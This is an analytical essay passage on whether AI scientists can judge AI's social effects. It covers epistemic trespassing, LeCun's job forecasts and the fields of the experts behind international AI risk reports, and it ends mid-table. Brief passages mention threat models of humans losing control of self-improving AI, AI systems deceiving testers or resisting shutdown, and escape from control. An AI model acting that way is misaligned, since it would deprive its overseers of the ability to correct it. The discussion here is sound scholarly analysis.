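# Can AI Scientists Judge AI's Effects on Society? Social Science and the Consensus on AI Risk

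## The dispute and its terms

Much of what governments and the public hear about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from AI scientists, meaning people trained in computer science, mathematics or engineering who build or study AI systems. They discuss jobs, elections, war and the survival of humanity as well as the technology itself. Critics argue that training in computing gives no special insight into labour markets or parliaments. Some add that a field with few social scientists will overlook certain risks and overstate others. AI scientists appear on both sides of this dispute.

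A recent example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a September 2026 paper with 22 authors. They warn that AI systems may soon do most of the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI systems, and that advances which now take years could then arrive within months or less. They call this sudden acceleration an intelligence explosion. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They also include the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, described the paper on the news site Axios as a warning from "AI pioneers", though that label fits Hinton better than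 an economist like Korinek.

The part about machines starts from measurements. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. To get from such figures to an explosion, Chan and colleagues use a small model. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the research labour that goes into improving it, whether people or machines supply that labour. Software then improves at the rate

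$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. Once AI systems do all the research, better software amounts to more researchers, so *E* grows in step with *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. On average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, every doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after roughly a year and a half progress runs ten times faster than today. These estimates are loose. They come from three subfields of AI research, and in two of the three the 90% interval includes values at which progress would fade instead. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which the authors discuss separately.

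The same authors' claims about society have a different basis. They fear that new capabilities will outrun society's capacity to adapt, bringing biological attacks, cyber attacks and disrupted labour markets; that humans will lose oversight of the research and then control of the systems; and that some state, company or faction will use a lead in AI to escape every check on its power. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a web summary of the paper, lists "large-scale labor disruption" among the risks, though neither text estimates how many jobs are at stake. On political power, Chan and colleagues write that existing checks "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". This is a general theory of why constitutions and balances of power hold, and they give no citation for it in that sentence, although the surrounding passage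 draws on work about cyber strategy, law and coups. A political scientist might answer that courts already restrain executives that have far more staff and information than any court, and that much depends on whether officials and soldiers obey. Chan and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, adding that automating the work of the state could reduce the human cooperation that a seizure of power needs. Whether it would do so depends on how armies and ministries work, which cannot be determined from the values of λ and β.

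They acknowledge the uncertainty. AI might become superhuman in mathematics long before it does in general, which would give society time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the arrival of new technologies, and the spread of AI to many users could help keep power in check.

The paper then recommends that governments obtain data on how far companies have automated their research, consider limits on how quickly capabilities may grow, and prepare emergency plans. It also warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

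### Three questions

Warnings of this sort mix three kinds of question. Capability questions are about what AI systems can or will be able to do. Effect questions are about what happens to people and institutions, given those capabilities. Policy questions are about what anyone should do in response, and their answers depend on values as well as facts. For example, they may depend on how much risk of catastrophe a society will accept to get medical cures earlier.

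In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. An estimate like Hubinger's combines three guesses: how capable the systems will become, how they will behave and what people will let them control, and whether governments and companies will step in. Someone could be an expert on only the first of these. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that journalists scarcely looked into where such claims come from because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, having worked at the two companies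 for about three years, but that some of his other statements fell outside his expertise.

Training in computer science is most relevant to questions about capability because it teaches people to build systems, test them and find out why they fail. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can debug a program can run the model and check. The model's effect on a labour market can't be tested this way, because nobody can run the same market with and without it. That effect depends on what employers buy, what the law allows, how customers react and whether displaced workers find other work, and a computer science degree covers none of this.

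The advantage has limits even where it is strongest. The equation above has a form that economists commonly use to study innovation. Its parameters rest partly on a count of published authors as a stand-in for research labour, and economists argue about proxies of this kind. Chan and colleagues also note that an AI system can succeed on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance, without raising productivity in real work. How fast capabilities grow over five or ten years depends partly on investment.

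Any answer to an effect question also depends on an assumption about how capable AI will be. An economist who reasons flawlessly about weak AI systems may still be wrong about AI's effects if the systems turn out to be more capable.

### What counts as social science

Social science is the systematic study of people and institutions. Economists study how prices, wages, employment and output respond to changes, such as a machine making one kind of work cheap. Sociologists study how groups, organisations and occupations form, and who gains or loses standing when they change. Political scientists study how people win, use and lose power, and why states fight or cooperate. Psychologists study how individuals perceive, learn, decide and come to trust or distrust what they hear. Anthropologists usually spend long periods among the people they study, to learn what a practice or a tool means to those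 who live with it. Researchers in science and technology studies examine how scientists and engineers produce knowledge and machines, and whose assumptions are built into them. Law and philosophy are neighbouring fields, not social sciences, so a paper co-written by a philosopher does not necessarily have a social scientist among its authors.

The branches of social science differ a good deal in method. Many economists build mathematical models or look for natural experiments in large data sets. Sociologists use such data too, but they also conduct interviews and spend months observing workplaces. Psychologists often run laboratory experiments, which can isolate a cause but may reveal little about behaviour outside the laboratory. The branches also differ in outlook. When a new machine appears, an economist is likely to ask what new work will emerge once costs fall, while a sociologist is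 likely to ask who will control the machine and on what terms. These are tendencies with plenty of exceptions, and colleagues in the same department also disagree, so social scientists are likely to give several different answers about AI.

### How people claim a consensus

A consensus on AI risk would mean that experts broadly agree on which AI risks are serious. People base claims of such a consensus on signed statements, assessment panels or surveys, and each kind of evidence can support a different conclusion.

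A signed statement shows that the people named endorse its wording, which helps rebut the charge that only cranks hold a view. But it does not show what share of readers signed, since nobody counts those who declined. Signatories can also still disagree about causes, timing and remedies when the statement is a sentence short enough to attract hundreds of signatures.

Assessment panels examine the evidence more closely. The experts behind the International AI Safety Report, or on the United Nations' AI panel, read the research and write down what they can jointly accept. Their conclusions reflect a chosen group's reading of the literature within a set remit, so they depend a good deal on who chose the group and which risks the remit names.

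Only a survey can show how opinion, including dissent, is distributed across a field. Researchers ask a defined population the same questions, and the survey's value depends on how they chose that population, how they worded the questions and how many people answered. A survey of machine-learning researchers about unemployment measures what those researchers believe about it.

None of the three shows by itself that a belief is true. Agreement is evidence to the extent that the people who agree have information about the question and reached their views independently. If a thousand researchers have all read the same dozen papers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be.

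The best-known signed statement is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a headline about "Top AI Scientists", claimed a coalition that included economists and political scientists, and called for action on present harms as well. The list of signatories labels each person either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure", and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson is in the second group. Four weeks before the statement, O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*,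 had reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, faulted Hinton for skipping over discrimination and hate language that were already hurting people. On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that the greater danger lay with people who use AI to gather wealth and power, that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to do so, and that other AI risks were more urgent. The two camps did not divide by discipline. Lazar is a philosopher, but Howard and Narayanan work in computing. So do the Montreal professors Lajoie and Sridhar, who objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* and who belong to Mila, the same research institute as Bengio.

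### Two claims to test

One of the critics' two claims is that AI scientists cannot reliably judge AI's effects on society. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts in one field pass judgment on a question in another where they lack the evidence or skills.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and used to be chief scientist of Meta's AI division, has made the charge bluntly. In April 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs, LeCun replied that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about what technological revolutions do to the labour market (Business Today, 2026). He said people should ignore Hinton, Bengio and LeCun himself on this topic and listen to economists. About two weeks later, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he gave his own opinion anyway,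 saying there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions. Hinton takes nearly the opposite view. According to Fortune (2026), he was arguing by 2025 that AI would bring massive unemployment and soaring profits, and he blamed the economic system, not the technology. The two can hardly both be right. They may disagree partly because they expect different things of AI's capabilities, but their common training doesn't settle the rest of the disagreement.

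Testing this claim requires comparing AI scientists' predictions about the effects of AI with those of economists and political scientists. If the social scientists predict no better, then a lack of training in social science explains little of the AI scientists' error.

The other claim is that the mix of disciplines in a field decides which risks the field recognises. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) and found that interdisciplinary perspectives on infrastructure, politics and the power of large technology companies "remain scarce". This fits the claim but is far from proving it. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers on extinction, catastrophe and uncontrollable AI, so they would have missed most research on, say, biased hiring software. Scarcity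 alone also does not show that the authors' training caused it. The September 2026 paper fits the claim less well. Computer scientists make up much of its author list, yet one of its three headings on risk concerns the erosion of political checks. Discrimination, the harm that Mitchell raised in 2023, appears under none of the three, though it is less relevant to a paper about a sudden acceleration of AI.

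Either claim could be true without the other. If AI scientists forecast unemployment as well as any economist but were interested only in catastrophes, their answers would be sound, but they would never consider biased hiring software. If they judged effects badly but took their topics from elsewhere, such as a minister's request or a newspaper scandal, bringing in sociologists might improve the answers without changing the topics. The two claims therefore need different evidence. Counting the disciplines of a report's authors can help explain which risks it covers, but only comparing predictions with later events can show whether those authors judge effects well.

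## The argument that AI scientists are judging outside their field

Critics usually put the charge against AI scientists in a sentence or two, as LeCun did when he told people to ignore Amodei on jobs. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. AI's effects on society depend on institutions, incentives and human behaviour as well as on what AI systems can do.
2. Judging how institutions, incentives and behaviour will respond takes evidence and methods that a training in AI does not supply.
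3. The public cannot tell where an AI scientist's competence ends.
4. Therefore AI scientists who pronounce on social effects do so with borrowed authority: people believe them because of what they have achieved in computing.

Even if every step of the argument is correct, AI scientists could still be right about AI's effects on jobs or elections. The argument's conclusion is about how much weight their claims should carry with people who can't check them.

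### How well the premises hold

The claim that AI's effects depend on institutions is the easiest to accept, and AI scientists seldom deny it. Even if an AI system could write any program that a junior engineer can, software companies might keep hiring junior engineers because customers bought much more software when it got cheaper, or because managers were slow to reorganise their teams. The claim is somewhat weaker for extremely capable AI. If machines did every job better and more cheaply than any person, managers' habits would make little difference to whether people found work, although tax and property law would still determine who was poor.

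Whether AI scientists lack the right evidence and methods is harder to settle. Someone who knows that AI can write code, and who sees companies hiring fewer young programmers, will naturally connect the two, but a labour economist has to rule out other causes first. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* lists several that economists have raised: higher interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic and remote work. Separating these causes takes payroll data, a comparison group and some knowledge of how hiring moved in earlier downturns. However, AI scientists know a good deal of statistics, and many could follow an econometrics paper with modest effort. The premise is true of their training, but it can only be presumed of a particular scientist, who may have read outside the field.

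Philosophers disagree about whether the public can tell when experts go beyond their competence. Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that laypeople can't reliably apply the usual tests for picking a trustworthy expert. For example, a reader might distrust a scientist who has a financial interest in the matter, but has no good way to tell whether a rival scientist is less biased by interests of their own. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues, by contrast, that judges, lawyers and jurors can often use an expert witness's credentials and track record to recognise when the witness has strayed outside their field. But courts have safeguards that someone reading a headline about a "godfather of AI" lacks, since opposing lawyers have every reason to expose a weak expert and the judge can exclude the testimony.

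Some social media users were sceptical when LeCun told people to listen to economists. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*, they replied that economists get things wrong too, and that Amodei probably had contacts in many industries. A few online replies are weak evidence of how most people react. Researchers could measure this directly by giving different readers the same forecast about jobs, attributed to either an AI scientist or an economist.

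### Two accounts of what is wrong with trespassing

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gave the argument its best-known philosophical form. He defines a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than a university discipline. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts in this sense can still be wrong, as Newton was about many things. Ballantyne's leading example of a trespasser is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers' studies found no such benefit.

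Most trespassing is less conspicuous and happens on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Examples include what killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and whether AI will raise unemployment. People who realise they have only part of what such a question requires have reason to be less confident. That reason concerns how they formed their belief and does not bear directly on whether it is true, so they may still be right by luck.

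Ballantyne examines three defences that would let a trespasser stay confident. The first is that the trespasser knows the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as an astronomer can say of astrology. But outsiders often dismiss a field too quickly, and finding out that it is worthless takes considerable effort. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, but then it would be odd that informed people still argue about it. The third is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Ballantyne expects this to be among the most common defences, and he tests it against research in psychology.

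In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at a target under water. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. In another study, professional historians interpreted documents about the opening battle of the American Revolution better than high-school students did. This was true even of historians who specialised in other countries, though specialists in American history did better still. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, about three quarters of the children gave a number.

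Ballantyne concludes that skills help less the more a new setting differs from the old one, and that people should look for a track record in a new field before they trust their own judgment there. By analogy, an AI scientist might judge labour markets better than a layperson and worse than a labour economist. None of these experiments involved scientists forecasting social change, so they don't show how large those differences would be. Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists, which critics often cite, is a single case and too little to establish a track record. Requiring a track record may be too strict, since a person who has repeatedly learned new subjects quickly has some grounds for confidence before building a record in another one.

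Ballantyne accepts several ways for experts to address questions outside their field. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele learned the relevant neuroscience when scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. They may also investigate a question without holding a confident opinion on it. They can make a conditional claim, such as "if the other field shows that *p* is true, then *q* follows". Amodei could have said that AI will soon be able to do the tasks that make up half of all tech jobs, and that the jobs will go if employers respond by cutting staff. He would then be making a claim about AI and leaving economists to judge how employers will respond. Experts can also work with someone from the other field who tests their answer, an arrangement Ballantyne compares to a right of way across another person's land.

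In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) argues that experts abuse their authority when they pronounce on another field in settings where novices could easily mistake their remarks for expert testimony. Novices are vulnerable because they depend on experts whose claims they can't check. DiPaolo wants an account that covers trespassers who never acknowledge what they are doing, whereas Ballantyne's reasoning is addressed to those who do. He also wants the explanation to depend on the trespasser's being an expert, because anyone can be overconfident. On this view, an AI scientist who holds a rash opinion about elections and keeps it private wrongs nobody, but stating it on the evening news can be an abuse of authority even if the opinion is correct.

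### LeCun on jobs

LeCun is a good test case because he accepts the argument but makes predictions about jobs anyway. In his interview with Axios, he again left AI's impact on labour to economists. Yet he also called the idea that AI would erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid", said that new roles would replace those that disappeared, and advised young people to go to college because AI would increase demand for educated workers. One of his reasons was that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains.

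Part of this lies within his field. LeCun also said that current AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning", and that is expert testimony, although other experts dispute it. The 15-year delay and the replacement jobs are matters of economic history. None of Ballantyne's three defences seems to help him there. LeCun says that economists know things he doesn't, no result in machine learning settles what employers will do, and he offered no record of employment forecasts. The delay is also weak support for his conclusion, because it suggests when large effects might arrive and is compatible with heavy job losses after the 15 years.

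LeCun might answer that he was only passing on what economists think. In April he had named five whom people should listen to: Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor. Economists do give him some support. A Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, cited by Platformer, found that half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. But later in 2026 Brynjolfsson helped organise, and Acemoglu signed, a statement called "We Must Act Now", which warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. LeCun could not have read it when he gave the interview. Its "may" and "could" are compatible with modest effects, but are much harder to reconcile with his claim that nothing about AI is qualitatively different. He could reasonably cite economists to support doubts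 about mass unemployment, but not to support his certainty.

DiPaolo's account focuses on the audience. Axios offered LeCun's views as advice from a scientist with more than 40 years in the field, to readers who might be choosing a degree. Such readers are easily misled about which field that was. LeCun's remark about economists works as a disclaimer, but the paper on expert witnesses argues that a disclaimer is not enough in court. A news interview is not a trial, and he may have meant to reassure people. He said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction, a claim about psychology that is also outside his field. DiPaolo would have little objection if LeCun had said all this in a seminar of labour economists, who would not take him for one of them, but Ballantyne would still object to his confidence.

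### Who should have a say

Several writers have applied the argument to AI in general, with different aims. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, on the Mercatus Center's site, argues for a division of labour. He compares AI experts with the public-health experts who had the dominant voice in American policy during the Covid-19 pandemic. In his view, they were trained to put safety above everything else, and the country kept its schools closed for far too long. He quotes Anthony Fauci, the best-known of them, saying "I'm not an economist." Cowen concludes that social and political scientists should design the checks and balances for AI. His analogy depends on a judgement of the pandemic response that many people dispute. It also concerns policy more than prediction. Economists can estimate the harm done by closing a school, but no discipline has special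 authority to decide how many infections must be prevented to justify that harm.

Someone in an online forum argued that the best printing-press mechanic of Gutenberg's day would have been a poor guide to what printing would do to the world. The same person thought the historian Yuval Noah Harari was better prepared than LeCun to explore the implications of AI. Another participant asked for more examples of outsiders who had foreseen an invention's consequences better than its inventors. Someone offered the idea of mutually assured destruction, crediting it to the Victorian novelist Wilkie Collins. One successful prediction picked in hindsight is weak evidence unless we also know how many novelists guessed wrong, and nobody knows what Gutenberg's mechanic would have predicted.

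In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) ask for more than a division of labour. Drawing on research into accidents such as Chernobyl, they write that their argument "is about jurisdiction". They object that researchers, companies and journalists rely on an unrepresentative elite of developers to explain what those developers' products do to society. They say Henry Ford and the New York planner Robert Moses used technical authority in the same way to control the social implications of what they built. Their political objection is that deferring to technologists reinforces the hold that the technology industry already has on public institutions. They also argue that harms from AI arise in sociotechnical systems, which include the people, organisations and rules around the technology, so purely technical expertise can't replace expertise about those systems.

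The political reason would hold even if AI scientists forecast perfectly, because a society may not want a handful of companies to define its problems. The reason about knowledge supports a narrower conclusion, that technical experts can't do the job alone. Specialists in organisations and safety might not manage alone either. Kroll and colleagues are arguing for a larger role for their own field, and that claim to authority deserves the same scrutiny as any other. Shared authority would not be new. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that scientists never held "unilateral sway" over nuclear weapons, biotechnology or forensic tools.

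Lazar and Nelson (2023) made a related complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal Science while governments were setting their research priorities. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and major AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. Engineers can test for safety if it means only that a model does what its operator wants. But if it also means that the operator doesn't use the model to spy on employees, examining the model alone won't show whether the system is safe. Lazar still wants engineers involved. After a workshop that he helped organise, Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society reported his view that deep technical work should be combined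 with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

Irving and Askell (2019) asked for something different in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, despite the title. They worked at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. A system that learns what people want from their answers may also learn their mistakes, so researchers need to know how bias, emotion and faulty reasoning affect those answers. Irving and Askell argued that only experiments on people could settle this. According to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, existing work was not enough because it often used simple tasks in video games or robotics, whereas the human problems might appear only in realistic settings such as conversations about values. Irving and Askell did not want to wait for machine learning to catch up, and their notice on OpenAI's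 site advertised full-time posts for social scientists to advance the experiments.

Irving and Askell ask social scientists to find out how people judge and argue, so that engineers can use the results to build a better training method. Cowen, Kroll and colleagues, and Lazar and Nelson want social scientists to have some authority over which problems matter and what anyone does about them. A company could hire a hundred psychologists on Irving and Askell's terms without giving any of them a say in whether it releases a product. Kroll and colleagues mention a study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic of safety claims, but they warn that a critic without independence or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

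### Replies

Social scientists can also make judgments outside their field. An economist who assumes that AI will resemble earlier machines is taking a position on what AI will be able to do, which her training does not cover. Ballantyne's principle implies that she should lower her confidence, as LeCun should.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment reduces the debate about jobs to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. People's disciplines do not predict their answers well. The paper groups the economist Anton Korinek with Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among "the alarmed", and Acemoglu with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among "the patient". Ignorance of economics can hardly explain Korinek's alarm. However, these are only a few prominent people, and the professions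 as a whole might divide differently.

The economics blogger Noah Smith disputes the idea that fields own questions. Ballantyne accuses the biologist Richard Dawkins of trespassing on the philosophy of religion. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on the blog Noahpinion, Smith asks why philosophers should own that territory when clergy, sociologists and anthropologists also study religion. He says that in practice, communities of people who accept and promote one another as experts decide who counts as one. Economists, sociologists, psychologists and computer scientists likewise all study AI and work. Smith's objection is serious for anyone who claims a question for one field, but less serious for Ballantyne, who already holds that questions can belong to several fields at once. If no field owns the question of AI and jobs, a computer scientist has as much right to raise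 it as an economist, but neither can answer it confidently without the other's evidence.

Credentials also stop mattering once someone can check the reasoning. An economist who reads Chan and colleagues' model of accelerating research can ask whether the estimates of λ and β are sound, and the authors' degrees won't change the answer. Rejecting the model because computer scientists wrote much of it would be a logical mistake. A minister with one afternoon to prepare for a debate, however, can't check the model, so she has to rely partly on who is speaking, and it is sensible for her to look for relevant expertise. The reply therefore defends a published argument much better than a one-line prediction on television, which gives listeners little reasoning to check.

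Some risks lie much closer to AI scientists' own field. Whether a system will deceive its testers or resist shutdown depends heavily on how its developers trained it and what it can do. Researchers can study both by experimenting on the system, and a sociologist has no obvious advantage there. Kroll and colleagues reject this framing. They hold that risk arises when components interact within real systems, so they decline to treat AI as a disaster in itself or to ask about hypothetical future inventions. Their view is persuasive for systems in use, where people decide how much access to grant. But whether a future system could escape those people's control depends partly on its capabilities, so a safety scholar who dismisses the question because of how past accidents happened is making a judgment about computing.

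Expertise in current AI systems may not extend to future ones. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, asks how far people should trust Hinton, Bengio and LeCun about superintelligence. A friend of the author dismissed the danger until he heard Hinton's warnings. The author credits the three men for their 30 to 40 years of work on neural networks, and further for persisting when most researchers favoured other methods. But the author also marks them down for choosing neural networks because they resemble the brain, which the author considers the wrong reason, and for failing to predict the recent speed of progress, as almost everyone else did. One commenter objected that the brain's abilities were a good reason to imitate it. The author concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any single expert deserves less weight here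 than on most other problems, because "there are no real experts in this domain" like the physicists who predicted the power of the atomic bomb. The three also disagree with one another about extinction, so deferring to all of them doesn't settle the question.

AI scientists can also learn social science, or work with people who know it. LeCun said that a technology chief executive understands labour economics about as well as the head of a Formula 1 team understands thermodynamics, but the head of a racing team employs engineers who understand thermodynamics very well. Kroll and colleagues describe a case of technologists learning how organisations behave. Large technology platforms keep their services running through site reliability engineering, which combines technical tools with failure limits that managers accept in advance, reviews after breakdowns, and delays to new features when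 a service exceeds its limit. Companies had good reason to learn this because they lose money when their services go down, but they have much less reason to learn how their products affect other people's wages.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a justified trespasser must also take the shape of the existing debate seriously, and know how and to whom to defer. Choosing whom is hard for an outsider. An AI scientist who asks Korinek to check a forecast may get a different verdict from one who asks Acemoglu, and Ballantyne admits that an outsider can't easily tell whether a collaborator represents the field. An economist's help also doesn't cover other fields, so Korinek's name on Chan and colleagues' paper is some reassurance about its economics but very little about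 its claims on seizures of power.

One of Ballantyne's own examples shows the limit of the argument. A mechanic knows two tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. If she knows that the quick test is reliable, she can sensibly skip the slow one. AI scientists could likewise rely on their judgments about jobs, elections and institutions if those judgments had a good record, whatever they had or hadn't studied. Without such a record, the argument gives people reason to be cautious and to ask which part of a warning is about the machine and which is about society. It cannot show that AI scientists judge effects worse than social scientists do, which only a comparison of their forecasts could settle. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the evidence for their own view, writing that the link between diverse teams and safety "needs more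 empirical study".

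## Who writes the AI risk reports and which risks they cover

If a field made up mostly of AI scientists overlooks certain risks, the gaps should appear in the reports that governments commission on AI risk. The two most prominent are the International AI Safety Report and a preliminary report from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The panel released its report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss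 AI (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Both reports summarise research without recommending policies.

### The people

Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are easier to count by field, because the panel's *Panel Members* page has a short biography of each one. A workable rule is to classify members by the field of training named in their biography or, if none is named, by their post and research. Under this rule, a computer scientist who studies fairness is counted under computing.

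On that basis, 29 of the 40 members, or 73%, come from computing, including machine learning and data science. Two are physicists, one trained as a physician, one is a philosopher and one, Ressa, is a journalist. Only two are social scientists. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics studies children's rights in digital settings. Leslie Teo was chief economist of GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, but now leads development of a large language model for Southeast Asia, so he could reasonably count as an AI developer.

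The fields of the other four are unclear. Awa Bousso Dramé has a doctorate from University College London, but her biography doesn't name the field. Andrei Neznamov leads research on AI governance at a Russian institute. Haitao Song is described only as an "AI expert". Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and graduated from Hangzhou University, according to his biography, which doesn't give his subject. If all four trained in computing, the share rises to 33 of 40. Even if all four are social scientists, there are only six social scientists in total.

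The rule misses some relevant knowledge because it counts both Aleksandra Korolova and Hoda Heidari under computing. Korolova holds a joint post in computer science and public affairs at Princeton and studies AI's effects on society, and Heidari's post at Carnegie Mellon is partly in "societal computing". Still, none of the 40 biographies describes a labour economist, a political scientist or a sociologist, although the panel has to write one section on the economy and another on democracy.

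The International AI Safety Report lists its contributors' employers but not their degrees, so they are harder to count by field. Bengio, a computer scientist, had ultimate responsibility for the report, and the writing team under him had full discretion over the content. The other contributors gave advice, which the writers could decline.

Of the 33 writers, 18 work at universities or academic research institutes, 13 work at think tanks, non-profits and similar organisations, and two are independent. A writer's discipline is seldom clear from their employer's name, so a full count by discipline would require checking all 33 biographies. Among the writers whose fields are well known, David Duvenaud, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists, and Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, is a philosopher. The writing group of 24 also includes the economists Sam Manning and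 Lucia Velasco and the psychologist Cameron Jones. These three belong to the team that controlled the text, although the list doesn't show who drafted which section.

Most of the 24 senior advisers are public figures, so their main fields of work can be identified. Seventeen, or 71%, work mainly in computing or engineering, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Four work mainly in law or public policy. The remaining three are social scientists: the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who, with Seth Lazar, had argued in 2023 that only a sociotechnical approach could make AI safe. Sorting the advisers by degree instead can give different results. Hinton, for example, took his first degree in experimental psychology. The advisers in computing and engineering did not all hold the same view of the risks. One of them, Arvind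 Narayanan, signed the 2023 reply arguing that extinction was not the urgent problem.

Countries and international organisations nominate a further advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only", according to the report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists 31 nominees and two vacancies. At least 18 of the 31 hold posts in governments, public agencies or international organisations. They include the chief science advisers of Canada and of New Zealand's business ministry, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and the head of Israel's plan for AI infrastructure. Six work at universities or AI research institutes, all in computing. South Korea's nominee is listed with the same post as Nigeria's, which is probably a clerical error. None of the posts is in a social science department, and the closest is Haroon Sheikh's research fellowship at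 the Dutch government's scientific council for policy. The nominees are better described as officials than as AI scientists, and they bring their governments' interests with them. Membership changed after the notice, as the 2026 edition's list of participating countries leaves out the United States.

Social scientists appear most often as informal reviewers. The 2026 edition lists many informal reviewers, including the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek and the psychologist Sander van der Linden. A reviewer can catch a mistake in a section on wages but has to persuade the writers to add a section on courts.

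The two bodies also share people. Besides Bengio, the UN panel includes Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to its advisory panel. Heidari was an author of that report's 2025 edition. Mila, which Bengio founded, reports that several of its members helped produce the UN report, and Mila staff also serve in the International AI Safety Report's secretariat. Both reports describe the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of harm may come too late to act on. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two reports should count for less than agreement between two independent ones.

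### The contents

Bengio and colleagues devote 51 pages of the 2026 edition to eight risks. The page counts below run from the start of each section to the start of the next.

| Risk | Pages | Main evidence in the executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | 5 | Documented cases of fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images; little systematic data on how common they are |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 | Persuasion experiments; some real cases, not yet widespread |
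| Cyberattacks | 7 | A competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software; attacks by criminals and state-linked groups |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 | Developers' own tests, which could not rule out help to novices |
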